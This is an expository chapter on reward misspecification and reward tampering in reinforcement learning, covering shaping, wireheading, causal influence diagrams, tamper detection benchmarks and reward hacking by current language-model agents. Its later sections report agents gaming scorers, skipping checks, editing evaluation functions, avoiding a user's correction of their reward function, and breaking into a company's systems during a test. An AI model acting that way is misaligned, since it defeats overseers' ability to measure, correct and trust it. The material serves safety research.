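Marklund and colleagues prove Theorem 1 only for the three-state example and leave a theorem about a broad range of environments to future work. They also think their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real systems, where a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact weighted average of $r$ and $V_*$. For more realistic cases, they rely on informal argument.

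Their best evidence comes from Atari agents that Ibarz and colleagues (2018) trained on reward models learned from human feedback. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to use a ladder to get a key. The agent can reach the top rung easily and any number of times, but it can complete the level only once. The trained agent stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely, and a video shows high learned reward as it climbs. This fits the theory well, but it does not establish that the labellers' expectations caused the behaviour. A reward model that had seen few clips of what comes after the ladder might have made the same mistake.

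In *Private Eye*, the agent moved left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding, and collected learned reward without catching him. Sometimes it jumped towards the suspect and missed. Marklund and colleagues suspect that the reward model also rewarded nearly catching him, which they regard as a separate error.

They also imagine an AI therapist for patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder. In exposure therapy, a patient might first resist the urge to wash their hands for a minute, then for longer. A reward model trained on comparisons between therapy transcripts may score the first short abstentions highly because they are a step towards a cure. But a cured patient leaves, and the AI gets no more reward from them. The AI could therefore get the most reward by keeping the patient repeating one-minute abstentions for years. The provider could fix this fault after noticing it,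 but the reward model might also score other intermediate steps too highly.

Their last case concerns an agent whose designers want it to shut down. If it earns reward for each step towards shutting down, it has a reason to stay on and keep taking such steps. The usual argument for why AI systems may resist being switched off is that staying on helps with almost any goal, but here the agent is rewarded directly for states in which it is still running.

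### Paying for progress

Designers can reward progress without these effects if they also take the reward back when the agent moves away from the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle, and rewarded it for driving towards the goal without punishing it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, explains the problem with a simpler track. The agent loses 1 point per step and gets 100 for reaching the goal, and the designer adds 3 for every step towards the goal. A step forward now earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so the agent can ride back and forth indefinitely and gain 1 point per round trip. The remedy is to give each position a *potential*, here 0, 3, 6 and 9, and add the change in potential to the reward. A step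 back then loses 4 points and a round trip loses 2, as it did before the designer added anything.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, prove that this works in general. Adding reward to guide learning is known as *shaping*. Their rule adds

$$F(s,a,s')=\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, where $\Phi$ is any potential function. Over the first $T$ steps, nearly all the terms cancel:

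$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=\gamma^{T}\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential is bounded and $\gamma$ is below 1, the first term on the right goes to zero as $T$ grows. The second depends only on where the agent starts. Shaping therefore changes every policy's return by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Klassen notes that nearly optimal policies also stay nearly optimal. Ng and colleagues show the converse, that a designer who knows nothing more about the environment can guarantee keeping the optimal policies only with shaping of this form.

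The potential can even be $V_*$. In the orchard, with no discounting, the robot would earn 18.6 on the day it loads the van. On the day it leaves the gate it would earn 0.19, because the 1.19 rise in potential slightly exceeds the van's hire cost of 1. It would earn another 0.19 on returning to waiting, because the reward of 20 for the delivery slightly exceeds the 19.8 drop in potential. A day of waiting also earns 0.19 on average, counting the small chance of loading the van. Leaving the van at the gate for a day still earns −1, because the potential does not change. The robot can therefore tell which action is better from the immediate shaped reward, without looking ahead. If $V_*$ itself were given as reward, by contrast, the robot would earn 18.6 again for every day that the van stood at the gate.

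The cancellation does not depend on the dynamics. If the designer computes the potential while the road is open and a flood then closes it, the shaping may slow the robot's learning, but it cannot turn a bad policy into the best one. A mistaken potential is therefore much safer than a mistaken reward. However, shaping does not fix faults in the original reward, and it requires the designer to already have that reward, which preference learning was meant to provide.

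### Advantage mistaken for reward

People who compare clips may judge how well the agent acted as well as where it ended up. The *optimal advantage* of an action is

$$A_*(s,a)=Q_*(s,a)-V_*(s)$$

where $Q_*(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. The best action in any state has an advantage of 0, and every worse action has a negative one. The *regret* of a clip is the sum of these shortfalls.

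*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) illustrates regret with two clips of an agent that loses 1 point per step. Both clips last two steps, so both have a partial return of −2. The agent walks straight towards its goal in the first clip, for a regret of 0, and directly away from it in the second, for a regret of 4. Most people would prefer the first clip. The paper cites earlier work in which regret described human preferences better than partial return did.

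If people choose by regret but the algorithm assumes they choose by partial return, the function it learns approximates $A_*$, and designers then use this function as a reward. Rewarding value can change which policies are optimal, but rewarding the exact $A_*$ preserves them because $A_*$ is the original reward shaped with $V_*$ as the potential. The best available reward in every state is 0, so an agent acts optimally by always taking the action with the highest immediate reward.

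The learned approximation is less safe. When all clips have the same length, adding a constant to every reward changes no comparison, so the data don't determine the constant. But the constant matters in a task that the agent can end. If some loop of states has a positive total reward, the agent can repeat it forever and never finish. If every loop has a negative total, the agent has an incentive to finish as soon as possible, even when the optimal policy is to carry on.

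Knox and colleagues tested this in 90 small grid worlds. They compared an agent that used the learned function as a reward with one that simply took the highest-scoring action in each state. The two performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs. In 73 of these, the sign of the best loop correctly predicted which agent would do better, and in the other two, both agents were near-optimal. The experiments used simulated preferences that followed the regret model, so they did not test whether people actually judge by regret.

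One partial remedy is to include clips that continue after the task has ended, with a reward of 0 for each further step. This gives the algorithm a fixed reference point. In the experiments, it moved the best score in each state closer to 0 but did not bring it to 0.

Their analysis also suggests why training chatbots on preferences works as well as it does. Developers commonly treat each reply as a separate task and ignore its effect on later turns. They do not justify this, although they would need to if the learned scores were rewards. But the scores may instead be advantages, which already take the later turns into account.

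Designers can also use loops to check a hand-written reward function. In a small environment, they can compute which loop of states earns the most reward per step and see whether it passes through the terminal goal. In the orchard, the van earns the most proxy reward per step by never leaving the gate. For a learned reward model in a large environment, designers may have to train an agent and watch where it lingers, as the agent in *Montezuma's Revenge* did on the ladder.

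The designer could also use counterfactual variation, showing the reward model the same loaded van with a sign nearby that says the road is closed. If the score drops and only the van's prospects have changed, the model is at least partly scoring value. If the score stays the same, the test is inconclusive, because the model may not connect the sign with deliveries.

### What behaviour reveals about reward

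An algorithm can also learn a reward from what a person does, an approach called *inverse reinforcement learning*. Suppose the person chooses actions at random but favours better ones, with probabilities proportional to the exponential of $Q(s,a)$. If $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability of action $a$ in state $s$, then

$$r(s,a)=\log\pi(a\mid s)+V(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[V(s')\mid s,a\big]$$

where $P$ stands for the dynamics. Behaviour in one environment reveals $\pi$, but any function $V$ can go into this equation, and each choice gives a reward that explains the behaviour perfectly. An observer with unlimited data would still have one undetermined number for every state.

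A second environment with different dynamics narrows down the possible rewards. The person has the same reward in both, so the two versions of the equation, each with its own $\pi$, $V$ and $P$, must give the same $r(s,a)$. With 25 states and 4 actions, this makes 100 equations for 50 unknown values of $V$. The second environment adds no information if its dynamics are the same, but if they differ enough, the equations determine the reward up to an added constant. That constant cannot be determined because adding it to every reward never changes behaviour when the task has no end.

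On an ordinary day, the fruit seller might carry crates to the dispatch bay because she wants fruit in the bay or because she wants it to reach customers. If she stops when the flood closes the road, she probably wanted the fruit to reach customers. If she continues, she may want the fruit in the bay for its own sake, or she may not have heard about the flood. The method therefore relies on knowing what the person believes about the dynamics.

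*Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) reports that Amin and colleagues (2017) and Cao and colleagues (2021) found less ambiguity about the reward when they combined behaviour from several tasks. It provides a general framework for such results and characterises every change to a reward that preserves a task's optimal policies. Some ambiguity can remain however many environments are used. If the reward may also depend on the next state, behaviour cannot reveal an added term of the form $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$, as long as $\gamma$ stays the same. This ambiguity is harmless because the term does not affect which policies are best in any of those environments.

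Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine (2018) tried to separate reward from value using a single environment. In their method, *adversarial inverse reinforcement learning*, one network produces behaviour while another learns to tell it apart from a person's demonstrations. The second network's score includes the expression

$$g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s)$$

where $g$ is meant to capture the reward and $h$ to absorb any shaping. The restriction of $g$ to states is essential. If $g$ could also depend on the action, it could represent the entire advantage while $h$ stayed at 0, and the result would depend on the dynamics of the training environment.

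They prove that $g$ recovers the true reward, up to a constant, under four assumptions. The true reward must depend only on the state, the outcome of each action must be deterministic, and the demonstrations must follow the noisy form of optimal behaviour described above. The states must also form a connected chain in which neighbouring states can both follow from some common earlier state, much as in Theorem 2 of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. The orchard fails the second assumption because moving from the common state succeeds only with some probability. A reward for obtaining a patient's consent before operating would fail the first unless the state recorded what she had agreed to.

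### Modelling what people anticipate

Preference learning can address the problem at its source by assuming that people look ahead. Marklund and Van Roy fit two functions to people's choices, a reward $r$ and a value $V$, so that each clip scores

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t)+V(s_T)$$

The designer then discards $V$ and trains the agent on $r$ alone. $V$ represents what the person expects to happen after the clip, and these expectations can be wrong.

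Marklund and Van Roy illustrate this with a robot on a grid that has a treasure to the right. A person who wrongly believes the grid wraps around, so that leaving on the left brings the robot back on the right, will prefer clips of the robot heading for the left edge. An algorithm that assumes people judge clips by partial return may infer that the left edge is rewarding. One that assumes people judge by advantage and know how the grid works makes a similar mistake. The two-function model can attribute the person's preference to a high $V$ at the left edge and leave $r$ correct.

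This separation provably works under two axioms. The first is that some reward function represents what the person wants over an endless future. The second is that the person compares clips by imagining how each would continue, given a fixed idea of the agent's policy and the environment's dynamics, and that the clip has no permanent effect on how often each state occurs in that imagined future. Under both axioms, if functions $r$ and $V$ together fit all the person's preferences between clips, then $r$ ranks endless futures as the person does. The condition on permanent effects is restrictive, since it seems to exclude a person who thinks that a burnt orchard would never grow back.

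The choice of comparisons matters as much as the choice of model. One-step clips from the same state reveal only $V$, because the reward of the starting state cancels out. Clips that end in the same state reveal only differences in reward, because $V$ cancels out. Suppose the seller compares "waiting, loaded van, delivery" with "loaded van, loaded van, delivery". She expects the same future after delivery in both, so the clips differ only in that the first has a day of waiting where the second has an extra day of van hire. The model predicts that she prefers the first clip about 73% of the time, which implies that the reward for a day with the loaded van at the gate is 1 lower than for a day of waiting.

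Marklund and Van Roy tested the method on a five-by-five grid with two simulated people who wanted the robot to reach the same corner. One believed that the grid wrapped around. The algorithm recovered the same reward from both, even without comparing clips that ended in the same state. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1, with rewards scaled from 0 to 1. Larger differences in value slowed learning, and using only pairs of clips with the same final state sped it up.

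An error of 0.1 may still be too large, since on the same scale an error of about 0.06 in the reward for the loaded van would keep it at the gate in the orchard. Marklund and colleagues worry more generally that separating means from ends perfectly may be too difficult, and that mixing them even slightly can cause severe misalignment.

The two-function model also works for people who judge clips by their rewards alone, since it can set $V$ to 0. But if people choose by advantage and have false beliefs about the environment, none of the three models reliably recovers what they want. The simulated people chose exactly as the model assumes, so the experiment does not show how well the method would work with real people.

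The method also assumes that people assign reward to states the algorithm can observe. Van Roy (2025) points out in *Reward Learning* that a person may keep track of a situation differently from the agent. If the seller cares whether a customer has already paid but the robot's record omits it, she will assign different rewards to two deliveries that look identical to the algorithm. Modelling her expectations will not make up for the missing fact.

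## Rewarding the record of success

A designer can fill a gap in the robot's record by having something record the missing fact. For example, the fruit seller could connect the robot to her till and give it a point for each delivery the till lists as paid. But the reward then depends on the till's list, which matches the payments only while the till works and nobody adds false entries. Any reward that comes from a sensor, a test, a scoring program or a human evaluator has the same weakness, because it depends on a record of success that an agent may be able to change without succeeding.

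### Wireheading

*Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) traces the word *wireheading* to 1954 experiments in which Olds and Milner stimulated "reward" directly through an electrode in a rodent's brain. In *Defining AI wireheading*, Stuart Armstrong says that an artificial agent wireheads if, instead of pursuing a goal, it manipulates a narrow channel meant to measure the goal, and the channel stops measuring it as a result.

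Armstrong's example is an AI tasked with raising air pressure. It wireheads if it rewrites its own reward counter, threatens the people who enter the readings, or builds a small dome around each barometer and pumps in air. Filling the atmosphere with carbon dioxide would be a disaster, but Armstrong does not count it as wireheading, because the AI would be changing the atmosphere itself and not just the measurement. The boundary is not sharp, since the small domes could grow until they merged into one dome around the planet. A reader replies that hardly any simple objective would make a medium-sized dome the best choice, so the unclear cases may seldom arise.

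Whether an act is wireheading also depends on what the designers want. Armstrong (2019), in *Wireheading is in the eye of the beholder*, imagines an AI that earns its reward when a human tester presses a button, and that tricks the tester into pressing it. This is wireheading if the designers wanted an honest verdict on the AI's behaviour. But if the tester is a meddlesome government inspector, and the designers only want the button pressed so that he will leave, the AI has done what they wanted. In the two-step test, the button press was a sign for the first designers and part of the target for the second.

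*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses a related term, *reward tampering*, for an agent's improper influence on the process that produces its reward. The paper distinguishes this from gaming, in which the agent exploits a flaw in the reward but leaves the process alone. For example, a robot that earns points for red items is gaming the reward if it paints stones red, because the stones really are red, but it is tampering if it tapes a picture of red apples over the camera lens.

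Wireheading is worth separating from other failures of a proxy because some remedies work only against tampering. One reader of Armstrong's definition questions the distinction, arguing that the remedy is always a reward that matches the real goal. But the remedies for tampering leave a faulty reward as it is and remove what the agent would gain by interfering with the measurement. To apply them, a designer first has to find out where the agent could interfere.

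### Drawing the inspector's mark

A *causal influence diagram* is a graph of what an agent can affect and what affects its reward. A square stands for a decision, a diamond for a utility (the quantity that the agent maximises), and a circle for anything else. An arrow into a circle or a diamond means that the item at its start can directly influence the item at its end. An arrow into a square means that the agent knows the value of the item at its start when it decides. No chain of arrows may lead back to where it started.

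Suppose the fruit robot earns a point for each apple that the inspector marks edible. Draw a square on the left for the robot's decision and a diamond on the right for its reward. Between them, draw circles for the condition of the fruit, the inspector's care and the number of marks. The robot can swap bad apples for good ones, so an arrow runs from the decision to the fruit. It can also distract the inspector, so another arrow runs from the decision to his care. The fruit and the inspector's care both affect the marks, and the marks determine the reward. Two paths therefore lead from the decision to the reward:

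- decision → condition of the fruit → marks → reward
- decision → inspector's care → marks → reward

The seller wants the robot to earn its points by the first path only.

Two more circles make the diagram more realistic. One is for overnight frost, which affects the fruit but which the robot can't influence. The other is for the shed floor, which the robot's wheels wear down but which has no effect on the marks.

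Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, define what it is for an agent to have a use for controlling one of these variables. Let $U$ be the agent's utility, $X$ a variable, and $o$ what the agent observes before it decides. There is an *instrumental control incentive* on $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[U_{X_d}\mid o\big]\;\neq\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[U\mid o\big]$$

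for some decision $d$. The right side is the utility that the agent expects from its optimal policy. The left side is what it would expect if $X$ alone took the value it would have had after decision $d$, while everything else followed from the decision that the agent really makes. If the two sides differ, the agent's influence on $X$ matters to its utility.

A designer can tell from the diagram's structure where such an incentive is possible, without knowing any numerical values. Everitt, Carey and their colleagues prove that a diagram with one decision admits an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through $X$ to a utility. Checking the whole diagram takes three steps.

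1. Start at the decision, follow the arrows forwards and tick every circle on the way. This ticks the fruit, the inspector's care, the marks and the floor.
2. Start at the reward, follow the arrows backwards and tick again. This ticks the marks, the fruit, the inspector's care and the frost.
3. Take the circles with two ticks. These are the fruit, the inspector's care and the marks.

The frost has only one tick because the robot would benefit from milder nights but cannot cause them. The floor has only one because the robot gains nothing by wearing it down, although it may still ruin the floor as a side effect. The inspector's care has two ticks, and the seller never meant the robot to use it.

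If no path runs from the decision to $X$, changing the decision leaves $X$ as it was, and if no path runs from $X$ to the utility, changing $X$ leaves the utility as it was. In both cases the two sides of the definition are equal, which proves half of the result. The other half of the proof takes any diagram with a path from the decision through $X$ to the utility and constructs a set of numbers that makes the two sides differ.

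A path therefore means that an incentive is possible, but whether it exists depends on the numbers. Suppose a crate holds ten apples, five of them edible. A careful inspector marks the five edible ones, and a distracted inspector marks all ten.

| The robot's decision | Edible apples | Inspector | Marks | Marks if the inspector had stayed careful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rest | 5 | careful | 5 | 5 |
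| Swap bad apples for good | 8 | careful | 8 | 8 |
| Distract the inspector | 5 | distracted | 10 | 5 |

The robot's only optimal decision is to distract the inspector. If it did so but the inspector were still as careful as he would have been after swapping, he would mark 5 apples instead of 10, so the robot has an incentive to control his care. If only the fruit were as it would have been after swapping, the distracted inspector would still mark all 10, so the robot has no incentive to control the fruit, although the diagram allows for one.

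### Missing arrows and missing circles

The criterion is reliable only if the diagram is accurate. A designer who knows that the inspector works in another building may leave out the arrow from the robot's decision to the inspector's care. The analysis then finds no incentive for the robot to influence how carefully he inspects. But the robot decides when the crates arrive, and if it delivers forty just before closing time, the inspector will hurry.

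A designer may also leave the inspector out of the diagram and draw an arrow straight from the fruit to the marks. The marks still get two ticks, but this looks harmless because the robot is supposed to earn marks by improving the fruit. The criterion flags variables, and a variable such as the marks can lie on both a good path and a bad one. The designer will see the bad path only if they have thought of the inspector as something the robot can affect. To show that the robot could move stickers, the diagram needs another arrow, directly from the decision to the marks.

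Drawing every conceivable arrow would not solve the problem, because almost everything would then have two ticks. Everitt and Carey's team accept that somebody has to know the causal relationships, but point out that many of them follow from the designers' own choices about the agent and its objective. They also note that a diagram does not show how strong an incentive is. The robot in the table would gain two marks by distracting the inspector instead of swapping apples, but the diagram would look the same if it gained a thousand. They add that diagrams are poorly suited to causal relationships that change over time.

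*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions* rightly concludes that these diagrams should be used only to claim that an instrumental goal is absent. Even that claim holds only for correctly drawn variables and arrows.

### Four places to interfere

In a simple system, the world produces an observation, a reward function turns it into a number, and the agent receives that number as its reward. Majha and colleagues count four places where an agent could interfere with this: the observation, the process that produces observations, the reward function and the final number.

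Their diagrams show that some of these matter only in certain designs. If the reward depends directly on the state of the world, no path runs from the observation to the reward, so the agent gains nothing by falsifying what it sees. That path exists when the reward function uses observations, as it must outside a simulation.

They tested the four routes in grid worlds between 7 and 20 squares wide, where an agent searched for a tile that dispensed reward. Each world also had a blue tile that interfered with one of the four stages. In one version, stepping on it set the agent's reward to about 10¹⁶ from then on. Agents that planned far enough ahead consistently went to the blue tile, while agents with less computing power did not always discover it. That fits the theory, although the experimenters had placed the opportunity within reach, and a real agent would have to find one itself.

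### Designs that cut the path

Everitt and Hutter's team propose changing what the agent optimises so that it cannot affect its reward by changing the reward function. They illustrate this with a grid world of rocks and diamonds. The user wants diamonds in a goal area, but the initial reward function mistakenly gives +1 for each rock and −1 for each diamond. If the agent visits the user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also step on two tiles that switch the value of rocks and of diamonds between −1 and +1.

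An ordinary agent maximises the rewards it will receive, whatever function produces them. It makes both rocks and diamonds count +1 and collects both.

The first remedy is *current-reward-function optimisation*. The agent scores all the futures it imagines with the function it has now, so a future in which everything counts +1 scores no higher for it. The agent's behaviour then depends on what it assumes about its own later actions. If it expects a corrected function to change its later behaviour, it has a reason to prevent the correction, so it avoids the user and gathers rocks. If it plans as though today's function would guide all its later actions, it has no reason to prevent or seek a change, so it passes the user as it normally would, receives the correction and gathers diamonds.

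A second group of designs lets the agent plan for corrections but gives it no incentive to influence them. In *direct learning*, the agent's utility depends on what the user really wants, and everything the user says or does is evidence about that. In the *counterfactual* design, the agent predicts which reward function the user would have chosen if the agent had followed some fixed, harmless policy, then optimises that function.

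| Design | What an optimal agent does with rocks and diamonds | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | Tampers, then collects both | No protection |
| Current function, anticipating later changes | Avoids the user and gathers rocks | Protects a mistaken function from correction |
| Current function, ignoring later changes | Accepts the correction and gathers diamonds | Does not prepare for corrections or guard against accidental changes |
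| Direct learning | Visits the user at once, then gathers diamonds | The designer must specify how the user's words and acts relate to the user's wishes |
| Counterfactual function | Predicts the correction and gathers diamonds | The agent must model events that never happened, and may ignore a real correction |

In direct learning, the agent never observes what the user really wants, so data can't teach it how the user's statements relate to those wishes. If the designer assumes that people always say roughly what they mean, the agent will misread a user who is speaking under pressure. Both designs in the second group can also take a lot of computation, and both leave the agent with an incentive to gather information. Everitt and Hutter's team mention an agent that forcefully interrogates the user to learn more about their preferences.

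All these results rest on assumptions that appear in the diagrams as missing arrows. One is that the reward function is private, so it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others could read the function, the agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate. Another is that rewards depend on the state of the world and not on which reward function is in force at the time.

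A perfect and unalterable reward function does not protect a robot's observations, so the robot still earns points for apples that are only pictures on its lens. One of two answers that Everitt and Hutter's team consider is a reward function based on the agent's entire history, which could withhold all reward once the agent has touched the lens. They prove that a suitable function exists whenever some predictable policy does the task reliably. However, the function in their proof rewards only that policy, and anyone who could write it down could program the policy instead.

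The other answer, which Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012, is to compute the reward from what the agent believes about the world. A robot that has taped a picture over its lens knows it did so, and does not come to believe there are apples in the crate. This works only if the reward function identifies the agent's beliefs correctly and the observations sometimes reveal whether the task is done. Majha's team also worry that an agent able to edit its own memory could insert whatever belief brings the most reward. Everitt and Hutter's team reply in effect that the agent gains nothing by this if it judges all its plans using its current way of forming beliefs, as it judged them using its current reward function. That again assumes the agent ignores how the change would affect its later actions.

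All these designs are intentionally narrow in scope. They would stop the robot from rewriting a rule that rewards red fruit, but the robot would still paint stones.

### Path-specific objectives

It is possible to remove one causal path to reward and keep the others. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls a variable *delicate* if it is hard to specify a reward for it and deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are the paper's example. Few people would want to specify which beliefs a recommender system should encourage, but it is reasonable to want the system to have no incentive to change them.

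Their agent judges each action $a$ by

$$\mathbb{E}\big[U(a,\,Z_{\bar a})\big]$$

where $Z_{\bar a}$ is the value that the delicate variable $Z$ would have taken if the agent had done some default action $\bar a$ instead. The agent gets credit for what its action achieves by every route except the one through $Z$. If the inspector's care is the delicate variable and resting is the default action, the robot's scores are those in the last column of the table above. Distracting the inspector scores 5 and swapping apples scores 8, so the robot swaps apples.

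Farquhar and colleagues first tested path-specific objectives on a small puzzle. An agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. An agent with a path-specific objective treats the person's position as delicate, evaluates the short path as if the person were still on it, and takes the long path. If this agent acts at random a tenth of the time and pushes the person in by accident, it then takes the short path, because it had not aimed to move the person. The designers are assumed to have overlooked a penalty of 11 for each push. With that penalty included, the ordinary agent scores −1 and the path-specific agent scores 1, or 0.9 with the random actions.

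Their second experiment simulated a recommender system with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users grew fonder of whatever the system showed them, so systems gained by making tastes more predictable. Treating tastes as delicate slowed the drift in tastes but did not stop it, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15% extra training time. Even a system that recommended articles at random changed users' tastes a little, and an accurate one changed them more because it kept showing users what they already liked.

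The remaining drift shows the main drawback. Removing the incentive makes an agent safe only if the delicate variable is *stable*, meaning that it comes to no harm when nobody is trying to influence it. Farquhar and colleagues know of no general way to prove stability. The fruit seller could have the same problem if an inspector receives only good crates for months and gradually stops looking. The inspector would become careless even though the robot has no incentive to make him so.

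The second drawback is that the designers must work out $Z_{\bar a}$, a counterfactual value they never observe. Beyond a single time step, experiments cannot in general measure the effect along some paths but not others, so the designers need a simulator or further assumptions. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a trusted policy, using a rule for how the variable usually develops, or freezing the variable at its present value. They show that several earlier proposals fit this scheme, including the current-reward-function and counterfactual designs. The scheme also has the same weakness as the diagram, because designers can protect only the variables they have thought of.

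Everitt and Carey's team describe the frozen version for recommenders. The designers train a separate model to predict what the user would click on, and reward the predicted clicks instead of the real ones. The model must predict what the original user would do, so they suggest training it on posts shown one at a time to people whose opinions haven't been changed by earlier posts. A seller could similarly reward the robot based on the marks that a model of the careful inspector would give. The robot then gains nothing by distracting the real inspector, but it may find apples that fool the model.

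### Detecting a false record

A designer who cannot remove the incentive to tamper can try to detect the tampering. As in the pointers problem, the designer cares about a hidden fact and has only the measurements as evidence. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) provides a test for detection methods in this situation. Each example has a text, several yes-or-no measurements and a true answer that the detector never sees in training.

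The examples come in two groups. In the *trusted* group, the measurements always match the truth, as on mornings when the seller watched every apple herself. In the *untrusted* group, most examples with all measurements positive are real successes, but some are fakes in which the outcome did not happen. The detector has to give real successes higher scores than fakes. Roger and colleagues measure the chance that it scores a randomly chosen real success above a randomly chosen fake, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector.

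They built four datasets.

| Dataset | The true question | Measurements | Training examples | Share that are fakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Is the diamond still in the vault after a short program has run? | The vault's shine, hardness and printed description | 25,000 | 8% |
| Generated stories | Will the AI in the story really make its target profit? | What an auditor finds on the bank's website, by calling the bank, and in the transactions | 3,825 | 13% |
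| Text properties | Does a text meet a certain condition? | Three features of a version that a language model has revised | 5,313 | 2% |
| Function correctness | Is a piece of code correct? | The results of 5 to 10 tests | 113,560 | about 5% |

In the diamond programs, a fake arises when a robber's code removes the diamond but a rock of equal hardness remains, and other code makes the vault report the right shine and description. The measurements of hardness, shine and description are all positive, although the vault contains no diamond.

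The simplest method trains a language model to classify the trusted examples and applies it to the rest. Several others start from a model that has already learned to predict the measurements in both groups, in the hope that predicting a false reading well requires representing how it comes about. One of these uses disagreement between measurements. When some are positive and others negative, tampering may have partly succeeded, so the method trains a *probe*, a simple classifier that works from the model's internal activity, to recognise such cases. It then applies the probe to cases where all the measurements agree. Another method looks for successes that seem unlike the trusted ones. A third removes from the model's internal activity the information about whether all the measurements are positive, then trains a probe on what is left.

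On the diamond programs, four methods beat the simple baselines. In their discussion, Roger and colleagues put all four well short of a detector trained on the true answers, but in their summary they put them close to it. On the stories, the probe for half-successful tampering did best but was still far from perfect. Some simple methods did worse than guessing there, because they had learned something from the trusted stories that led to wrong answers on the others. On the text properties, the same probe did notably better than the baselines. On code, no method closed much of the gap, and the simple baselines beat the more sophisticated methods.

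One reason may be that the underlying models could not predict the measurements well enough. When predicting whether all the measurements would be positive, they scored 0.93 on the diamond programs but only 0.80 on code and 0.75 on the text properties, on the same scale from 0.5 to 1. Code is also the most realistic of the four, although showing the model the test cases in advance is unrealistic.

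These 2023 results come from small models, and the fakes came from hand-written templates and language models following instructions, not from an agent that had learned to tamper during training. Such an agent would presumably leave fewer half-successful attempts, which the best method depends on. The text and code datasets contain no failed attempts that leave strong evidence, which Roger and colleagues consider a serious departure from real tampering.

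### Current models and their scorers

Language models now work as agents that write code, run programs and check their own results, and many of their tasks are scored automatically. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek multi-step tasks that contained shortcuts. A model could skip a required check, guess an answer from incidental information in the task, or alter a function used in the evaluation.

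Thaman compared two related DeepSeek models to see how reinforcement learning affects shortcut-taking. DeepSeek-V3 took shortcuts in 0.6% of cases, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had further reinforcement learning, took them substantially more often. This is a single pair of models, but the difference is what one would expect if training on scores teaches models to pursue scores. Some models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions. Thaman suggests that the usual safety training suppresses shortcuts only as long as the model can find the honest solution. A low rate of cheating on easy tasks is therefore weak evidence that the rate will be low on hard ones.

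METR, which measures what AI systems can do, encountered the same behaviour when estimating the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that it completes half the time. Because this is calculated from the model's record of success, METR had to decide how to count runs in which the model cheated. In a June 2026 post, it gave estimates of 11.3 hours, about 71 hours and over 270 hours, depending on that choice. METR does not regard the figures as robust, but the highest is more than 23 times the lowest, which would be very unlikely if cheating were rare on the tasks that determine the estimate.

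In August 2026, METR reported on a July incident in which OpenAI agents being tested on their cyber skills broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. METR judged that the agents seemed motivated mainly by finding out how the test's scorer worked, and less by stealing the answers.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes instrumental control incentives from intentions, and concluding that such models want high scores conflates the two. A task has an instrumental control incentive when the best policies would gain or lose by controlling a certain variable. An intention depends on a particular agent's reasons for choosing its policy. An agent can intend to bring something about only if a path runs from its decision through that thing to its utility. A correct diagram can therefore rule out an intention by showing that there is no such path, but a path alone does not establish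 an intention.

At least three explanations fit these models' behaviour. A model may value the score for its own sake. It may be trying to do what the user asked and treat the scorer as the best available statement of that request. Or it may have no view about scores and simply repeat methods that happened to earn reward in training. In Thaman's benchmark, 72% of the episodes with a shortcut included explicit reasoning in favour of it, which is some evidence against the third explanation. It does not favour the first over the second, because Thaman reads much of this reasoning as presenting the shortcut as a legitimate way to solve the problem. A model's written reasoning also may not be what produced its action.

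The Hugging Face incident is just as hard to interpret. Knowing how a scorer works is useful to an agent that wants points, to one that wants to know what counts as finishing the task, and to one that fears losing credit for correct work. To tell these agents apart, researchers need a case in which the agent knows that the score and the user's wishes conflict. Audits for hidden objectives try to construct such cases. For example, if the user says that the scorer is broken and that she will ignore its result, an agent that was using the score to learn her wishes should lose interest in it, while an agent that values the score itself should keep pursuing it unless it has some reason to hide this.

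## Categories with an outside circumstance in their definition

Telling an agent that its scorer is broken tests only a circumstance that somebody already suspects. A goal can also depend on a circumstance that nobody has thought to vary. For example, the noon rule accepts edible fruit before noon and inedible fruit afterwards. It passes every morning trial, and an auditor who checked only the inspector and the stickers would find nothing wrong with it. A designer would therefore like to check directly whether a category's definition contains an outside circumstance.

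Philosophers also want such a test, because not every category can be used to predict the future from the past. Nelson Goodman showed this in the late 1940s by inventing categories much like the noon rule.

### Grue and bleen

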